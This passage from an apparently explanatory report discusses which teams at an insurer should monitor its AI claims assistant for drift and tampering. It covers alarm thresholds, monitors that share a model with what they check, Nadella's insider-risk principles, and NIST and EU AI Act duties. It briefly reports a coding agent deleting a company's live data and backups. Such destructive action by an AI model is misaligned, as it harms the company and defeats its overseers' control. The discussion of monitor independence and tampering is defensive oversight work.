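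Rare tampering can still matter if it does enough damage. If one confirmed change in 50 were tampering, and each case did 50 times as much damage as an ordinary fault, tampering would cause about half of all the damage. The insurer knows neither number, so it cannot dismiss tampering just because most drift is innocent.

Security teams lack subject knowledge. An analyst can see that refusals have risen, but probably cannot judge whether a customer had a good excuse for reporting a theft on day 45. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that cybersecurity teams may also lack the expertise to identify attacks on AI systems. Analysts who judged labels would also have to read customers' claims, which raises a privacy problem.

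Security staff can still respond to an alarm without judging labels themselves, because handlers can agree the correct labels for the probe set in advance and a program can count the errors. The security team can then see, without opening an email, that errors have risen from 16 to 32 out of 400.

**Extra alarms leave security teams less time for real attacks.** How much less depends on the insurer's thresholds. Suppose it tests each of its three AI systems separately on ten groups of cases, 30 tests in all, and each false alarm takes two hours to check.

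| Schedule | False alarms a year if nothing changes | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly tests at a 1% threshold | About 16 | About 31 |
| Daily tests at a 5% threshold | About 550 | About 1,100 |

A security team could spare 31 hours a year. Checking 550 false alarms would take more than half of one person's working time, and analysts would probably learn to ignore them. The insurer can avoid this by having another team repeat each test before alerting security, though this would delay alerts slightly.

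**A wide definition of security blurs responsibility.** Cooper (2026), in *The new AI risk problem no one leader fully owns*, describes chief information security officers as becoming the "enterprise trust authority". A role that broad could weaken checks elsewhere, because handlers might leave wrong labels for the security team to find while the security team assumes handlers are correcting them.

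People who work on AI monitoring are unsure who does what. Rao and colleagues write that one participant at NIST's workshops did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a traditional security flaw. Others asked who was responsible for fixing problems and who could act on a finding. This confusion is one reason for a single reporting desk. A handler who notices odd refusals cannot know the cause, and should not have to guess whether to report a fault or an attack.

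### Shared ownership at the insurer

The insurer can answer most of these objections by dividing the work, provided that each task has one owner.

| Task | Owner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run drift tests and confirm alarms | Monitoring team | It keeps the baselines and knows the normal variation |
| Decide whether the new labels are wrong | Claims handlers | They know the policies |
| Look for tampering | Security team | It can read access logs and preserve evidence |
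| Get an explanation from the provider | Contract manager | The contract sets out what the provider must disclose |
| Decide whether to stop the assistant | Incident commander, with the head of claims | The decision affects both safety and staffing |

The monitoring team could belong to the risk department, engineering or even security, but which department it belongs to matters less than whether its alarms reach the other owners.

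The insurer also needs a rule for when security takes the lead. Security might lead when no recorded change explains an alarm, when someone has edited a prompt or document without approval, or when the new outputs benefit particular people or firms, such as a repair firm whose invoices suddenly all get the label "pay".

Suppose the monitoring team confirms 12 changes in a year. Seven match entries in the insurer's own change log and three match notices from the provider, so security investigates the other two. An intruder could edit the system prompt on the day of a planned model update, so a match does not rule out tampering. Security could therefore check the access logs for half an hour after every confirmed change, which would take six hours a year.

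This arrangement requires more coordination than giving everything to one team, and a company with only a few technical staff may not manage it. One person there could do several of the tasks, but preferably the person who builds the assistant would not also decide whether it is working. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026), a guide based on more than 1,200 resources, suggests which kinds of team are likely to carry out each step but does not prescribe roles. It also advises organisations to build on the processes they already use for other software, which suits the insurer because its security team already has a way to receive and rank incidents.

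### Monitors that depend on what they watch

A monitor can fail at the same time as the system it checks if both rely on the same model. Suppose the insurer uses an AI judge to check refusals, and a fault adds 200 wrong refusals a day. A judge built on an unaffected model might flag 70% of them, or 140. A judge that uses the same model through the same alias may have the same fault and flag only 10%, or 20. The insurer would then see only a small rise in errors and might do nothing.

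Sharing a model is only one way for a monitor to lose its independence.

| What the monitor shares with the assistant | What could go wrong | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The judge accepts the assistant's new mistakes | Emails with labels that handlers agreed in advance |
| The provider | An outage or a government order stops both | A count of labels on the insurer's own computers |
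| The logs | Emails missing from the log never reach the monitor | A comparison of emails received with emails logged |
| The manager | Someone whose bonus depends on the assistant plays down bad results | A direct line from the monitoring team to the risk department |

Buying the judge model from another company only partly solves the problem, because different companies' models often make the same mistakes. Simple checks that use no model, such as counting refusals or comparing dates, are more independent but cover fewer kinds of error. Customers' successful appeals are independent of every model the insurer uses, but they arrive late and only from people who complain.

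Independence is a reasonable argument for involving the security team, which usually has no stake in whether the assistant saves money. An internal audit or risk department could be equally independent. Participants in NIST's workshops asked how anyone could trust a company to monitor its own compliance, and moving the work between departments does not fully resolve that concern.

#### Hyman and Rachlin's warning signs

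Andy Hyman's framework, the Marginal Point of Systemic Drift, also treats lost independence as a warning. "Systemic drift" here means that people are gradually losing the ability to check a system, not that its outputs have changed. The Next Web's *Monitoring systemic drift may guide the next phase of organizational resilience* lists five signs that Hyman and his partner Jeffrey Rachlin consider most serious when they appear together:

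- Outputs change faster than people can verify them independently.
- Alerts and reviews no longer give an accurate picture of what the system does.
- Nothing in the way the system is set up brings its drift to light.
- Delays grow between an action and the moment when decision-makers learn of it.
- Oversight relies on the same systems that it is supposed to check.

The insurer would show the last sign if its judge and assistant used the same model. The list may be useful for discussion, but there is little evidence that the signs predict failures. Hyman and Rachlin applied the framework to an incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's live data and backups within seconds, but they did so afterwards, when warnings are easy to find. Testing the framework would require recording the signs in many systems before any failures, then comparing how often systems with and without them failed.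 The Next Web's article is promotional. It quotes only Hyman and Rachlin, and gives neither thresholds for the signs nor an outside assessment.

### Nadella's case for treating models as insider risks

On 10 October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published an essay on X arguing that companies should treat advanced models as insider risks. Security teams use this term for the danger that a trusted person with access to important systems turns hostile or has their account taken over by an attacker. Nadella's reason, quoted in Financial Express' *'Insider risks'*, is that any capable actor with such access "can make mistakes or be compromised". He does not assume that models are malicious. He adds that nobody can trace a model's outputs to particular training data or weights in the way that engineers can often trace a program's behaviour to particular lines of code.

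NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026) summarises Nadella's seven principles. Two of them are that no model should verify its own work and that the process for validating a system should not depend on the model under evaluation. Another calls for continuous testing of whole systems for failures, attacks and changes, which would cover drift as well as tampering. Nadella also wants companies to set a model's permissions from outside the model, keep tamper-resistant records of its actions, and make sure that an authorised person can stop it mid-task.

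These controls are useful whatever the cause of a problem, which supports having one programme for both accidents and attacks. However, the comparison with insiders does not show that security should do all the work. Security staff decide which rooms and files an employee can open, but they do not normally grade the employee's work. Similarly, the insurer's security team would control which tools the assistant can call and protect its logs, while the claims department would judge its labels.

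The comparison also fits some systems better than others. An agent that can make payments has much the same powers as a trusted employee. The insurer's assistant can only look up a fraud score and suggest a label, so its main danger is that handlers accept its mistakes. The Vanguard USA's *Nadella says AI models need an emergency brake* notes that the essay expresses a personal view and announces no Microsoft product or policy. However, Microsoft supplies AI models and infrastructure to companies, as NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI* points out, so it may gain if customers buy more controls.

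### What guidance and law ask of deployers

Current guidance has more on the need to monitor AI than on which team should do it. Rao and colleagues' report for NIST, published in March 2026, describes problems but sets no requirements. It leaves open who should monitor, how often, and whether minor AI features in commercial products need monitoring. Participants wanted organisations to set a baseline and a "deviation threshold" that triggers a review, but the report recommends no values.

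NIST's voluntary Cyber AI Profile applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. Its three parts cover securing the components of AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and countering attacks that use AI. According to American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks*, the profile complements a separate NIST framework that covers broader risks, such as bias and fairness. If an ordinary update caused the insurer's assistant to start refusing more claims in Polish, the broader framework would seem to fit better.

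The profile is also at an early stage. *Jana Farmer and Yusef Abutouq Cybersecurity Insight* dates the profile's preliminary draft to 16 December 2025 and reports that an initial public draft would follow. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 and held a workshop that month to inform the next draft. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues summarise the workshop in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*.

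NIST's planned incident guidance may put attacks and malfunctions in separate categories. Raunak and Cihon list hallucinations and sycophancy as malfunctions but do not mention drift. Their proposed work on malfunctions focuses on national security and public safety, so wrongly refused claims for burst pipes would be a low priority. The insurer would also have to respond before it knew which category applied. NIST's notice of 2 November, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters still to be clarified. MeriTalk reports that NIST has set no deadlines for the guidance.

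ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for how organisations manage AI. Companies that adopt it must decide what to monitor, how and when, and assign responsibility for the work, but they can choose which department does it.

The EU's AI Act requires both providers and deployers to monitor high-risk systems. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems once the systems are on the market. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a system according to the provider's instructions and to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Deployers who have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. The deployers' duties start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for those in regulated products.

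Article 26 of the EU AI Act would cover a model that priced life insurance, but probably not the insurer's claims assistant. An insurer that complied with the internal-governance rules in EU financial law would meet its monitoring duty as deployer of the pricing model. The Act places that duty on the organisation, which can assign the work to its security team, its risk department or the managers who use the system.
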